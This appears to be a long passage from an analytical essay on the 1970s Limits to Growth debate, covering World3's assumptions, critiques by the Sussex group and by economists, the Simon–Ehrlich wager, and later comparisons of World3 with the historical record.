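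The team calculated that chromium, which had one of the longest supplies in the book's table, would last 420 years at current use but 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. With the same growth and five times the reserves, it would last 154 years. The corresponding figures for copper were 36, 21, and 48 years.

An economist would object that use does not keep growing at 3% until the last ton is gone, because the price rises first. The team knew this, and one of its members, William Behrens, built a separate model of a mineral with a 400-year supply. The model included ore grades, extraction costs, improving technology and substitution. In it, the price stays low for decades and then climbs steeply, so buyers use the metal more carefully or switch to something else. Mining practically stops after 125 years, when users have replaced the metal in 60% of its original uses and about 5% of the supply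 remains at a prohibitive cost. Doubling the reserve extends mining by 20 years.

So the common complaint that the modelers ignored prices is too simple. In Behrens's result, people give up one metal over more than a century, roughly as Solow would have expected, which is not much of a catastrophe. The catastrophe appears in World3, where all the metals and fuels run down together.

### World3's standard run

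World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. American Scientist columnist Brian Hayes translated the program line by line and counted about 150 equations. Of these, 12 track stocks, 21 track flows, and the rest carry information between parts of the model. To calculate life expectancy, for instance, the program multiplies factors for food, health services, pollution and crowding, then limits the result to between 20 and 80 years. The equations contain more than 400 numbers that the team had to measure, estimate or guess.

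The resource sector is the simplest in World3. Hecox notes that in Forrester's earlier World2, natural resources were the only stock with no inflow. World3's resources have no inflow either, so they can only fall. The model also treats coal, oil, iron and every other mineral as one substance.

The team called its main simulation the standard run. It begins in 1900 with 1.6 billion people and assumes that the world will go on working much as it had for the hundred years before the book appeared. In 1970 nothing seems wrong. The population is 3.5 billion, and industry, food and services per person have all been growing exponentially. About 95% of the resources of 1900 are still in the ground, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

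But resource use keeps growing, and as the best deposits run out, industry has to devote more of its capital to extracting each ton. That leaves less for new factories. At some point investment no longer replaces the machines that wear out, and industry begins to shrink. Farms have come to depend on its fertilizer, pesticides and fuel, and hospitals depend on its equipment, so food and health care decline too.

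The population keeps rising for a while because babies take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age and, the team assumed, people take a generation or two to change the number of children they want. The team estimated that a population could keep growing for up to 70 years after couples began having too few children to replace themselves. In the standard run, the population stops growing only when hunger and poor health care push up the death rate. In Hayes's version, resources run out by the middle of the twenty-first century.

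Rising costs therefore do appear in World3, but their effect is nearly the opposite of what economists expected. Economists argued that expensive copper would give firms a reason to search for a replacement, whereas in World3 expensive resources take capital away from the rest of the economy. World3 also has only one generic resource, so manufacturers in the model have nothing to switch to, although the team later listed discovery and substitution among the technologies it had built in.

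### What happens when the limits move

The team's estimate of resources might have been too low, so they doubled it in the model. Industry then grew larger and produced more pollution than the environment could absorb. Food production fell and the death rate jumped. American Scientist describes this collapse as even harsher than the original.

Pollution is dangerous in World3 because its effects arrive late. The team had studied the pesticide DDT, which passes from soil and air into the sea and then into fish. They calculated that if the world began phasing out DDT in 1970 and stopped using it by 2000, the amount in fish would still rise for 11 years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995, so anyone who waited for visible harm before acting would face worse harm for years.

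The team had better evidence for the delay than for the damage. Nobody had data on how worldwide pollution affected life expectancy, so the team sketched several possible curves and chose one. That curve assumes that ten times the pollution level of the time would hardly shorten lives, while a hundred times would shorten them a great deal. The team reported that other curves did not substantially change the model's behavior, but the pollution crisis in these runs still depends on a relationship they called a best guess.

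They then added technologies, all starting in 1975. "Plentiful resources" in the table means a doubled stock, with recycling that cuts the need for newly mined material to a quarter. Pollution control cuts pollution per unit of output to a quarter, and better farming doubles the yield of the land. Perfect birth control prevents all unwanted births, but people still have the children they want.

| Technologies added to the standard run | What stops growth |
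|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Plentiful resources | Pollution |
| Plentiful resources and pollution control | Food shortage |
| Plentiful resources, pollution control and better farming | Pollution |
| Plentiful resources, pollution control and perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All four | Depletion, pollution and eroded farmland together |

Growth ends before 2100 in every case. Removing one limit lets population and industry grow until they meet another. Forrester's World2 behaves similarly. In an exercise from the Cultural Evolution Society's *Model 8*, a teaching version of World2, students halve the normal birth rate from 4% to 2%. The smaller population lives much better for a time, but pollution rises sharply and then everything crashes.

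These runs are weaker evidence than they seem that technology can't prevent collapse, because each technology in the table improves once and then stops, while industry keeps growing. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets two doublings of output. At the 7% growth of the 1960s, output doubles about every ten years, so the cut offsets only about 20 years of growth. Economists at Resources for the Future raised this objection, testifying that the team had biased its case by letting population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology advanced, if at all, in separate steps.

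### Boyd, the Sussex group and steady improvement

World2 had no technological progress, as the Cultural Evolution Society points out. Robert Boyd added it in a 1972 note in *Science*, and the simulated world no longer collapsed when technology could keep improving along with everything else. A simpler farming model in the teaching course behaves the same way and can grow without limit once its technology improves.

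Boyd's experiment showed that someone who believed technology would improve fast enough could build that belief into Forrester's model and get a pleasant future out of it, though it left open whether technology would improve that fast.

The Sussex group made a similar change in *Models of Doom* (1973). *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) strongly criticizes the group's optimism but quotes its findings at length. When the group added continuing technical progress to agriculture, the physical limits on food moved beyond the period the model covered. Adding enough technical progress in every sector, including resources and pollution control, had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". Christopher Freeman, who introduced the book, wrote that technical change was central to the two groups' differences.

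The exponential reserve index shows why steady progress changes so much. The r in the formula is the growth in resource *use*. If output grows by 3% a year and manufacturers learn to use 2% less of the resource per unit of output each year, use grows by only about 1%. For a resource with a 400-year supply, the results are:

| Yearly saving per unit of output | Growth in use | How long the resource lasts |
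|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 86 years |
| 2% | 1% | 161 years |
| 3% | 0% | 400 years |
| 3.2% | −0.2% | 805 years |
| 3.25% or more | −0.25% or less | Forever |

The formula that made a fivefold increase in the stock look almost useless also allows a finite stock to last forever, if savings outpace growth by just a quarter of a percentage point indefinitely.

New techniques also have to arrive in time. If use grows by 4% a year, the 250-year supply that World3 assumed lasts only 60 years. If new techniques arrive after ten years and make use fall by 1% a year instead, the supply never runs out. If they arrive after 40 years, what remains lasts only another 36. A modeler who expects long delays and an economist who expects prompt invention can therefore agree on every number except the arrival date and still reach opposite conclusions.

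### The Meadows team's reply

The team answered the Sussex group in a chapter added to *Models of Doom*. They were not surprised that exponential growth could continue in a model with "exponential technologies", but they denied that real technology behaved that way. In their view, it advanced unevenly, depended on what society chose to pursue, and arrived late.

Technology also took time and money. In the passage that Resilience's *Re-reading The Limits to Growth* quotes, the team wrote that real technologies address particular problems and "take a long time to develop". The 1972 book reported that a large beet sugar factory could remove the first 30% of its organic waste for less than $1 a pound. Beyond 65%, each additional pound cost more than $20, and at 95% it cost $60. Farming showed a similar pattern. To raise world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966, farmers increased their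 yearly spending on tractors by 63%, their investment in nitrate fertilizer by 146% and their use of pesticides by 300%.

These figures count against the idea that people can clean up the last of their pollution as cheaply as the first. They are weaker evidence about invention, because the sugar factory's costs are those of the methods available around 1970, and a new process could lower the whole cost curve. The Sussex group assumes that such processes come along steadily, and costs from a single year can't refute that.

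The team also denied having forgotten technology. MacNeil quotes the thirtieth-anniversary edition of the book, which explains that health care, birth control, better farming, and resource discovery and substitution operated in World3 from the start. Users could turn on recycling, pollution control, and erosion control in any year. In 1972, the team did not think these technologies were established enough to assume that everyone who could afford them would adopt them.

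The dispute was partly about what belongs in a model. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the Sussex project, complained that World3 left out how societies purposefully adapt through politics, economics and invention. The Meadows team had left much of this out deliberately, to show what would happen if people did not choose to change course. At least one Sussex author, William Page, wrote that the team was showing the possible consequences of present trends and was not trying to predict the future.

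The book forecasts, "with some confidence", that without major changes to the system, growth in population and industry will certainly stop within a century, though it says repeatedly that its graphs are not predictions. It compares them to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will slow down, stop and fall, without knowing how high it will go. The comparison assumes something the critics denied, that a force like gravity was pulling down the world economy.

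Finally, the team argued that even large changes in the model's numbers usually altered the timing of the collapse without preventing it, because the model's behavior came from its feedback loops. Critics disagreed. MacNeil cites a 1976 analysis in which Vermeulen and de Jongh called the model "very sensitive" to small numerical changes. The reserve formula suggests how both sides could find support. Multiplying the stock by two or even five only delays the date it runs out, but a much smaller change can keep it from running out if it turns growing use into shrinking use. The team mostly tested changes in the size of the limits, while Boyd and the Sussex group changed whether the limits kept moving.

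### How much of the collapse was assumed

Solow was right to charge that the modelers had assumed their conclusion, at least about the end of growth. World3 contains a resource that can only shrink, a finite amount of farmland and a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Its technologies either improve up to a fixed limit or improve in a single step. Industrial growth has to stop under these assumptions, and as American Scientist notes, it doesn't take an elaborate computer model to show that exponential growth can't go on forever.

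Growth need not end in a crash. In the logistic equation, a population meets a fixed limit and levels off. World3 overshoots because it combines fast growth with long delays, and the team had independent reasons for many of those delays. Children take years to grow up, DDT takes years to reach fish, and power plants take years to build. The model also produced some results that a reader could not easily have guessed, such as cheap resources leading to a pollution crisis. In the run with all four technologies, population even stops growing for a time, because the team assumed that people want fewer children as they become richer, but the team included nothing comparable to slow the growth of industry.

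The claims about how deep and miserable the collapse would be have the weakest support. The team had not tried to model how people would behave once growth ended, and they wrote that any validity the model had ended at the point where "collapse begins". The falling curves that made the book famous therefore mostly cover a period for which the team was not willing to defend the model.

World3 gave economists a good reason to take delays seriously, and their 1974 models did not address it. It gave them much less reason to expect technology to advance in single steps, because the team had built that assumption into the model. The Sussex group built in the opposite assumption, so more computer runs could not settle which was closer to the truth. That required evidence about how fast techniques had improved and how long people took to adopt them, and the two sides disagreed about what would count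 as evidence.

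## What each side counted as evidence

Four years after *The Limits to Growth* came out, Meadows tried to explain why economists and system modelers kept misunderstanding each other. Much of her paper covers the dispute between system dynamics and econometrics, which uses statistics to test and quantify economic theories. She thought that people in each school had learned its assumptions in training and rarely reexamined them. She was describing two of the three kinds of disciplinary prior, model structures and standards of proof, more than the third, starting probabilities.

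### Two ways to build a model

Meadows gives the example of a government about to lift price controls on natural gas. An econometrician asks what the market price will settle at and how much extra profit the gas companies will make, which requires precise numbers for the next few years. A system dynamicist asks how the change will affect the way the country uses up its gas over the long run, which requires the rough shape of a curve over decades.

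Econometricians treat much of what moves an economy, such as the weather and foreign governments, as coming from outside the model, and they forecast it separately. System dynamicists try to put the causes inside the model, in loops where people's decisions change the situation they later respond to. A system dynamicist would attribute the energy crisis of the 1970s less to the Arab oil embargo than to shrinking reserves, prices that had been too low, and rising expectations.

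Econometricians build their models from things that somebody has measured. One theory holds that people in a modernizing country come to want more, so they spend less now and invest the savings. Nobody records what people want, but governments do record literacy, which can stand in for modernization:

**consumption = a + b × literacy + error**

The econometrician collects past figures and finds the values of a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If the line fits well, the econometrician can use the equation to make forecasts.

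Meadows considered this constant checking against data the great strength of econometrics, but it limits what a model can contain. Models mostly leave out motives because there are no statistics on them. The calculation also can't separate the effects of causes that rise and fall together. She quotes an econometrician who wrote that economic theory offers ten or twenty influences on consumption or investment, but researchers rarely try to estimate more than four or five. The forecast also depends on the relationship staying the same, which is hard to count on near a limit that nobody has reached.

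System dynamicists start from how they think the system works. They draw on statistics, laboratory measurements, conversations with decision-makers, and hunches. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), a book that grew out of a conference of global modelers, includes Donella Meadows's defense of this practice. She argued that leaving causes out because data are lacking implies that they are unimportant, which is "often the one thing about them we ...".

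She guessed that econometricians spent 5% of their time deciding on a model's structure and 95% estimating its numbers, and that system dynamicists did the reverse. The two schools also used the same words differently:

| Word | What an econometrician means | What a system dynamicist means |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The value of something at a particular date | Whether the system will grow, swing or collapse |
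| Sensitive | A small change in one number alters the forecast | A change in one number alters the whole pattern, such as from growth to decline |
| Valid | The results fit past data by statistical tests | The parts are realistic, the model roughly reproduces history, and nothing absurd happens under extreme conditions |

These definitions explain part of the argument over whether World3 was sensitive to small changes. If a small change moved the collapse by twenty years, the MIT team could fairly call the model insensitive, while an econometrician would have called it sensitive. But if a small change prevented the collapse, the model was sensitive by either definition.

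Econometricians also complained that system dynamicists designed their models to give the results they wanted. According to Meadows, a system dynamicist would reply that this was easier in econometrics, where a modeler could feed in dozens of outside influences. She thought an unscrupulous modeler in either field could get away with "outrageous fiddling".

### Forrester's argument with Howard and Holt

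Meadows reprinted a conversation from a 1962 book to show how such exchanges went wrong. In it, Forrester discussed models of companies with two critics, Howard and Holt, whom Meadows describes as mathematical economists. This was ten years before World3.

Howard wanted to see the sales, production and inventory that Forrester's model predicted plotted alongside the company's actual figures. Forrester said this was the wrong test. Random events affect a company every day, so his models included random disturbances. Two identical copies of a model, given different disturbances, soon produce different results. Employment may rise and fall in the same way in both, but it will peak at different times. Even a perfect model of the company would therefore fail Howard's test. Forrester wanted to compare general characteristics, such as how stable employment was.

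Howard asked how anyone could tell whether the characteristics matched. If he saw no resemblance and Forrester did, they had no way to settle the matter. Forrester admitted that this was "a very troublesome question", but said that doctors, lawyers and engineers had no such objective test either. Holt remarked that Forrester would put a number on something as vague as integrity when building a model, but would not accept numerical tests of the result, even for employment, which companies measure.

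Forrester was right about the two curves, but Holt had the stronger argument about testing. Random events make it unreasonable to expect a match on every date, but it is still possible to measure how far employment swings in the model and how many months pass between peaks, then check both against the company's records.

World3 was harder to test because it has no repeating cycle. Its standard run has one rise and one fall, and by 1972 only the rise had happened. A simple example shows how little the rise could reveal about whether growth has a limit. Suppose one economy grows by 2.94% every year, while another follows the smooth version of the logistic equation, with an r of 3% and a limit 100 times its starting size. Their sizes stay within 2% of each other for the first 70 years, which is as much history as World3 could draw on. World statistics going back to 1900 are probably not accurate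 enough to show so small a difference. By year 200, the unlimited economy is about 330 times its original size, while the limited one is only 80 times as large as it was and its growth has slowed to about 0.6% a year.

A model could therefore pass Howard's test and still be badly wrong about the future. Neither standard of proof was neutral, because a distant limit leaves almost no trace in the data. An econometrician has little reason to include such a limit in a model, so the model forecasts more growth. A system dynamicist can include the limit on physical grounds but has no data to show how far away it is.

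The title *Groping in the Dark* comes from a story about this trade-off, in which a man drops his key at home but looks for it outside because the light is better there. In the editors' version, a global modeler tells a more rigorous colleague that the colleague is trying to move the lamp closer to the key, while the modeler is searching in the dark.

### Could the two schools understand each other?

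Meadows took her explanation from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. She used his term "paradigm" for the mixture of theory, methods and standards that scientists absorb in training, often without being able to state the rules. Kuhn thought that people with competing paradigms disagree about which problems matter and what a good answer looks like, so neither side can prove its case to the other. He called such paradigms incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. In his view, a scientist who changes sides does so all at once, as when an ambiguous drawing suddenly looks like something else.

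Meadows wrote that she believed and hoped the two schools were less cut off from each other than Kuhn's theory implied. She thought both could survive by answering different questions, as species do by living in different habitats, but she couldn't imagine combining their philosophies in one model.

Much of the growth debate supports her milder view. Boyd and the Sussex group changed an assumption in the modelers' own programs and got results that both sides could interpret. Jahoda even put her objection, that the modelers had left out a feedback loop, in terms any system dynamicist could understand. In her postscript to *Models of Doom*, which MacNeil quotes, she suggested that decision makers' responses to urgent problems might be "the most powerful negative feedback loop" (also called a balancing loop) and prove the forecasts wrong. She worried that *The Limits to Growth* would paralyze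 those decision makers, and that readers of her own team's rebuttal would relax.

A later paper also suggests that the gap was narrower than Kuhn's theory would imply. In *The unavoidable a priori, revisited, or deriving the principles of SD*, Moxnes (2007) starts from Bayesian statistics, which combines prior knowledge with data, and from methods for choosing the best policy under uncertainty. Moxnes treats these as ideals that different schools could share and finds that system dynamics is consistent with them for an important class of problems. If that is right, the schools differ mainly in the shortcuts they take.

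Meadows's admission of bias should be taken seriously. She had trained as a physical scientist, was fairly new to system dynamics, and had little practical experience of the other methods. She wrote that the hardest problems in her field arose with clients, who were under short-term pressure and often couldn't take the modeler's broader view. This criticism was rather flattering to modelers, but she also acknowledged that system dynamicists had no rigorous procedure for testing how much their results depended on uncertain numbers. That admission was more damaging, because the MIT team had relied on such tests to defend World3.

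Meadows and her coeditors handled bias differently in the 1982 book, by giving two accounts of how global models had changed as more economists became involved. The models had come to cover fewer subjects and shorter periods, in more detail. In the first account, economists were choosing variables by convention and losing sight of the world's largest problems. The editors then noticed how biased this sounded and wrote a second, in which economists had replaced "zealotry and leaps of faith" with sound scientific practice. They invited readers to pick whichever they preferred.

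### Economists who do not fit the account

Meadows was describing econometricians, but the models that Solow and Stiglitz published in 1974 were theoretical. Solow and Stiglitz used them to ask what could happen over an unlimited future. An econometrician who insisted on measured relationships would have objected to these models nearly as much as to World3, since nobody had measured the elasticity of substitution for an economy that had almost run out of a resource. Economists evidently had more than one standard of proof, and were willing to learn from a model without data if its assumptions were simple and its mathematics was clear.

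She wrote that economists paid much more attention to where a system would settle than to how it got there or how long that took. That part of her description does fit these models. Solow's was open to the criticism because substitution in it happens without delay.

Nordhaus came closer to the econometric standard in his 1973 critique of Forrester, where he complained of "a spurious and misleading precision" (quoted in MacNeil). But people outside economics made the same kind of complaint. The thirteen Sussex authors included a political scientist as well as economists, and two of them, Cole and Curnow, wrote that without firm evidence any relationship the modelers assumed between pollution, farming and industry "must be arbitrary". The MIT team replied that its critics were attacking "the straw man of perfection", because governments had to make decisions before anyone had a perfect model.

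MacNeil accuses the Sussex group of a double standard because it wanted precise data on pollution but was willing to take technical progress on trust. For example, the group thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power to supply almost inexhaustible cheap energy within 30 years. MacNeil, who openly favors an economy that no longer depends on growth, calls this attitude "toxic positivity".

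The charge is only partly fair. The Sussex authors needed no data on future technology to show that the forecast of collapse depended on an assumption. But they also expected technical progress to continue, and their evidence for this came from a period when most resources were still plentiful.

Training in economics didn't determine which side a person took. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly had the same training as Solow's supporters but sided with the modelers in accepting physical limits. In a 1975 paper that MacNeil quotes, Georgescu-Roegen guessed that economists had been irked into "direct or veiled insults" because the MIT team's work looked like econometrics but didn't meet its standards. Like Meadows, he thought standards of proof were behind the hostility.

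### Ecologists and economists

Many ecologists agreed with the modelers but had learned a different standard of proof. According to Meadows, most system dynamicists were engineers, industrial managers and physical scientists. Ecologists valued field observations and disagreed among themselves about theory. Norgaard quotes the ecologist Roughgarden, who called ecological theory "no more than a collection of tools", while others still hoped to find general laws. Ecologists and modelers did share a model structure, in which populations grow toward a limit and may overshoot it.

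Norgaard argues that having many methods made ecologists better at abandoning mistaken ideas. For about half a century, they believed that ecosystems with more species were more stable. By the mid-1970s, mathematical work had shown that the arguments for this belief mixed up several meanings of "diverse" and "stable". After a period of bitter division, ecologists replaced the general rule with more specific ones. Economists faced a similar challenge in 1956, when Lipsey and Lancaster proved that standard policy advice can fail if more than one of the assumptions behind the market model is false. Norgaard says economists discussed the proof for a while and then kept giving the same advice.

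These are only two cases, and Norgaard chose them to support his argument for using many methods. He also points out that economists did not all agree, since Marxist and institutional economists had long criticized the market model.

Two decades after the growth debate began, the demographer Keyfitz (1991) found the same division in writing on population and the environment. In *From Malthus to Sustainable Growth*, he reported that most of those calling for drastic change were biologists, while most of those who saw little danger were economists. He compared them to followers of different religions. Both groups included eminent scholars, so their reputations couldn't settle the matter. He blamed the disagreement on the way universities and journals divide up knowledge, which left economists without a vocabulary for ecology and ecologists without one for prices or substitution.

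Keyfitz also noticed that the two groups drew opposite conclusions from what they did not know. Some economists and politicians wanted more facts before they would restrict growth to protect the environment. Keyfitz replied that people make every economic decision under uncertainty, from buying a dozen apples to setting the money supply, and that not knowing how the planet works is a reason to disturb it less. More data would not have resolved this disagreement quickly, because it was about what to do in the meantime. That depends partly on whether unnecessary restraint or unexpected damage would be worse.

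He proposed that each side accept the other's findings for the sake of argument. Economists would say which policies they would recommend if growth were going to turn much of the planet into desert, and biologists would say how they would prevent this if markets were wiser than governments. The exercise could separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about policy. It would have helped less with the central question of the 1970s, whether new techniques would arrive in time, because neither side had established an answer that the other could accept for the sake of argument.

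### When the standard decides what counts

Neither camp's use of evidence can be separated from its priors, because a standard of proof is itself a prior that determines which observations a person treats as evidence. The falling extraction costs that Barnett and Morse documented were strong evidence to economists who trusted long statistical series, but very weak evidence to a modeler who expected costs to stay low until late in a resource's life. A modeler could put a manager's account of why a company responds slowly to shortages straight into a system dynamics model, while an econometrician would have to wait for someone to measure the response.

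The two sides disagreed about whether World3 took account of prices, and looking for a variable called "price" in the program could not settle the question. In the 1982 book, Meadows and colleagues reprint the team's explanation. When something becomes scarce, its price rises and people respond. The team had left out the middle step and linked scarcity directly to the response, assuming that prices signal scarcity accurately and with little delay on a scale of 200 years. Real prices can be late or misleading, so the team thought World3 was, if anything, too stable. An economist could reply that the team had included only the responses it had thought of, whereas a high price rewards people for finding others.

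One fair test of a standard of proof is whether people apply it to their own assumptions, and neither side did so consistently. Economists objected to relationships that the modelers hadn't measured, but their own optimism depended on an elasticity that nobody had measured where it mattered most. The MIT team would not assume that technologies it considered unproven would spread, but it sketched, without data, the curve linking pollution to life expectancy.

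Global modelers, both engineers and economists, eventually agreed that they had only partial information about how much growth the planet could support. Meadows and colleagues added that "optimists read optimistically and pessimists read pessimistically" whatever information there was. The modelers also agreed that they should test their models much more thoroughly against the real world. Econometricians already compared forecasts with later data, and one of Meadows's tests was whether a model could roughly reproduce what had happened. Both schools therefore had reason to accept what happened after 1972 as evidence, although Forrester and Howard had never settled how closely a model had to match the data.

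## What happened after 1972 and who changed their minds

Several of the best-known forecasts of the 1970s can't be checked yet because their dates have not arrived. In World3's standard run, industry and population keep growing through the 1980s and turn down in the twenty-first century. The prosperity of the 1980s therefore matched both the modelers' graphs and the economists' expectations. Because it was about equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio close to one), people had little reason to change their estimate of a later collapse.

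Other claims had earlier dates. The table includes two from *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel in which Meadows, Meadows and Randers reran World3 with newer data.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich (1968): hundreds of millions starve to death | 1970s | Did not happen |
| *The Limits to Growth* (1972): growing use exhausts known copper reserves | About 1991 | Did not happen |
| The same, with five times the known reserves | About 2018 | Did not happen |
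| *The Limits to Growth*: carbon dioxide in the air reaches 380 parts per million | 2000 | It reached about 370 |
| Solow (1973): an active pollution policy costs about 2% of American national product | 2000 | The cost was already 2.1% in 1990 |
| Sussex group (1973): fusion supplies almost unlimited cheap energy | About 2003 | Did not happen |
| *Beyond the Limits*, main scenario: food per person peaks in 1994, then falls 40% | About 2024 | Food per person rose |
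| The same: industrial output per person peaks, then falls about 4% a year | From about 2010 | No such fall |
| *The Limits to Growth*: growth in population and industry stops | By 2072 | Not yet due |
| Stiglitz (1979): nearly boundless energy at reasonable cost | By about 2079 | Not yet due |

Ehrlich's famine forecast is the clearest failure. Famines killed people in the 1970s, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions he had forecast. Ehrlich also said he would bet even money that England would not exist in 2000. These predictions came from one ecologist, not from World3, but people often cite their failure as if it refuted the model.

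Robert Stavins, an environmental economist, complained in 1992 that by the estimates in *The Limits to Growth*, the world should already have run out of gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead. He was using the book's figures for known reserves, which assumed no new discoveries. But the book also gave a later date for copper, based on five times the known reserves. That date has now passed too, and mines are producing about 40 times as much copper as in 1900.

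The carbon dioxide forecast was the modelers' best. In *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, eoinaldo calls the match remarkable and points out that the book's critics largely overlooked it. The match is a little less remarkable when measured by the increase. From a level of about 325 parts per million in 1970, the team expected a rise of 55, and the actual rise was about 45. Still, they were right about the direction and roughly the size of a problem that later became central to the debate.

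### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The most famous test of the two outlooks was a bet offered by Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland. Simon thought that shortages prompted so much searching, recycling and invention that resources ended up cheaper than before. Anyone who disagreed could pick some raw materials and a date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their prices would not rise by then. Ehrlich and the scientists John Harte and John Holdren accepted and picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

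HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, describes the contract, which the parties signed on October 6, 1980. The basket held $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay if it cost less. The bet would be void if the United States was at war on September 24, 1990.

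All five metals became cheaper. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about a fifth, while chromium and nickel fell only slightly. The basket lost 36% of its value. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. This was more than 36% of $1,000, apparently because they counted the loss in 1990 dollars, and American consumer prices had risen by nearly 60%. Ehrlich enclosed no note, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' review of Paul Sabin's history of the wager.

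Simon had some luck with the dates. Meadows (1991) noted that an oil shock had pushed metal prices to a peak just as the bet began. Had it ended in 1989, chromium and nickel would have been up. Researchers have since asked who would have won in other periods:

| Rerun | How it adjusts prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues: 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | For inflation | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
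| Kiel and colleagues: 84 twenty-five-year periods | For inflation | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Our World in Data: each metal separately, by decade since 1900 | For inflation | About even |
| HumanProgress: 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | By hourly pay | Simon wins 54.2% |
| HumanProgress: 73 periods, leaving out wars | By hourly pay | Simon wins 69.9% |

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) concluded in *Luck or skill?* that Simon had been lucky, since the 1980s were among the 15 worst of their 99 ten-year periods for Ehrlich's side. But neighboring periods share nine of their ten years, so the 99 periods contain only about as much information as ten separate decades. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the periods, which is therefore not far from what chance might produce.

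HumanProgress got a different winner mainly because it measured the metals' prices by how long a blue-collar worker would have to work to buy them. Pay rises faster than most prices when an economy grows, so this measure favors Simon even when a metal's inflation-adjusted price stays flat. It is a reasonable measure of whether people can afford more copper, but a poor measure of whether copper is getting harder to find. Leaving out war years helps Simon further, probably because HumanProgress counts the War on Terror as a war and so drops much of the commodity boom of the 2000s.

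Kiel and colleagues found that the boom gave Ehrlich's side its best ten years on record, from 1998 to 2008. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) replied that prices had risen because people in China and India were becoming richer and buying more, which was not the future Ehrlich had warned about. That is fair, but the same reasoning applies to Simon's win, because prices can also fall when the world economy is weak, as Meadows thought they had in the 1980s.

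The bet tested whether population growth would make these five metals more expensive within ten years. Ehrlich thought it would, and he was wrong. The bet could not test his worries about pollution or his forecasts about food, which had been the main subject of his work. Nor could it test whether a collapse would come in the middle of the twenty-first century. Even in the modelers' simulation of a single metal, the price stays low for decades before it climbs.

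Our World in Data finds that, after inflation, the five metals cost about as much in recent years as in 1900, although annual nickel production has grown 250-fold. This longer record is better evidence for Simon's view than the check because it covers more than a century and an enormous rise in demand. Like Barnett and Morse's cost data, it doesn't show what happens when a resource is nearly exhausted.

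In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski treated the five metals in Ehrlich's bet with Simon as an investment portfolio and asked what each man could have known in 1980. They concluded that someone in Ehrlich's position who picked the metals and amounts carefully should win more often than not.

Ehrlich did not change his mind after losing his bet with Simon. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but said he was more worried about the planet's declining ability to absorb human impacts. Meadows compared his reaction with that of the loser of another bet from the same year. The climate scientist James Hansen had wagered $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three measures, and he won within six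 months. The loser, the greenhouse skeptic Hugh Ellsaesser, said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion had not changed.

Ehrlich and Ellsaesser decided only after losing their bets that the results meant little. They had a point, because one decade of prices or one year of weather is weak evidence. But by accepting the bets, they had agreed beforehand that the results would mean something.

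The two sides never agreed on a rematch. Simon offered to bet $20,000 on the same terms, but Ehrlich and a colleague proposed a different bet. Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* quotes a passage in which Ehrlich and his wife later explained that the proposal was partly meant to make Simon retract his claim that all environmental trends were positive. They added that bets were "a poor way to settle disputes". Simon wanted to bet on prices and Ehrlich no longer did, so they were again arguing about what counted as evidence.

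### World3 against the record

Other researchers have compared World3 with what happened. Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, published *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* in 2008. Turner plotted figures for 1970 to 2000 on population, food, services, industrial output, remaining resources and pollution against three of the 1972 runs. The standard run fit the figures better than a run with many new technologies or one in which people chose to stabilize population and capital.

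Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) used a later version of World3 and nearly two more decades of data. Herrington compared data on ten variables, including human welfare and ecological footprint, with four runs of the model. The run in which the world stabilizes fit worst. The best fits this time were a run with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution crisis, and a run with extensive new technology, which ends in a milder decline.

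In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters until its output followed the historical data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still produces overshoot and collapse, but most of its curves peak somewhat higher and a few years later.

These studies correct the common belief that events after 1972 had already refuted World3, but they are much weaker evidence that a collapse is coming. The runs in Herrington's study stay close together until about 2020, so the data reveal little about which one the world is following. The studies also compared the data only with versions of World3, and not with a model in which technology keeps improving and growth continues, as the economists believed it would. Both models could have fit the same decades, like the two growing economies described earlier, one limited and one not.

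The variables that cause the collapse are the hardest to measure. Nobody knows how much of the world's resources remain, so Turner used a range of estimates for energy resources. He used carbon dioxide to represent pollution in general. A good fit between the recalibrated model and the data would not test the model, because researchers used the same data to set its numbers.

The forecasts in *Beyond the Limits* were a stricter test because they gave dates for the turning points, and the dates for food and industry have passed without a downturn. If industrial output per person had fallen by 4% a year since 2010, it would now be little more than half its peak. Supporters can say that the model put the peaks too early and that the recalibrated version has fixed this. But the predicted peaks would also keep moving later if Boyd and the Sussex group were right that technology keeps pushing the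 limits back.

According to eoinaldo, the Sussex researchers Cole and Curnow found that starting World3 in 1850 instead of 1900 made its simulated world collapse by 1970. Donella Meadows acknowledged that the model could not simulate the transition from the Industrial Revolution to whatever comes after it. The economists' main objection was that World3 could not produce that kind of technological transformation. Because it would have missed the last one, it is a poor guide to whether there will be another.

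### What each side conceded

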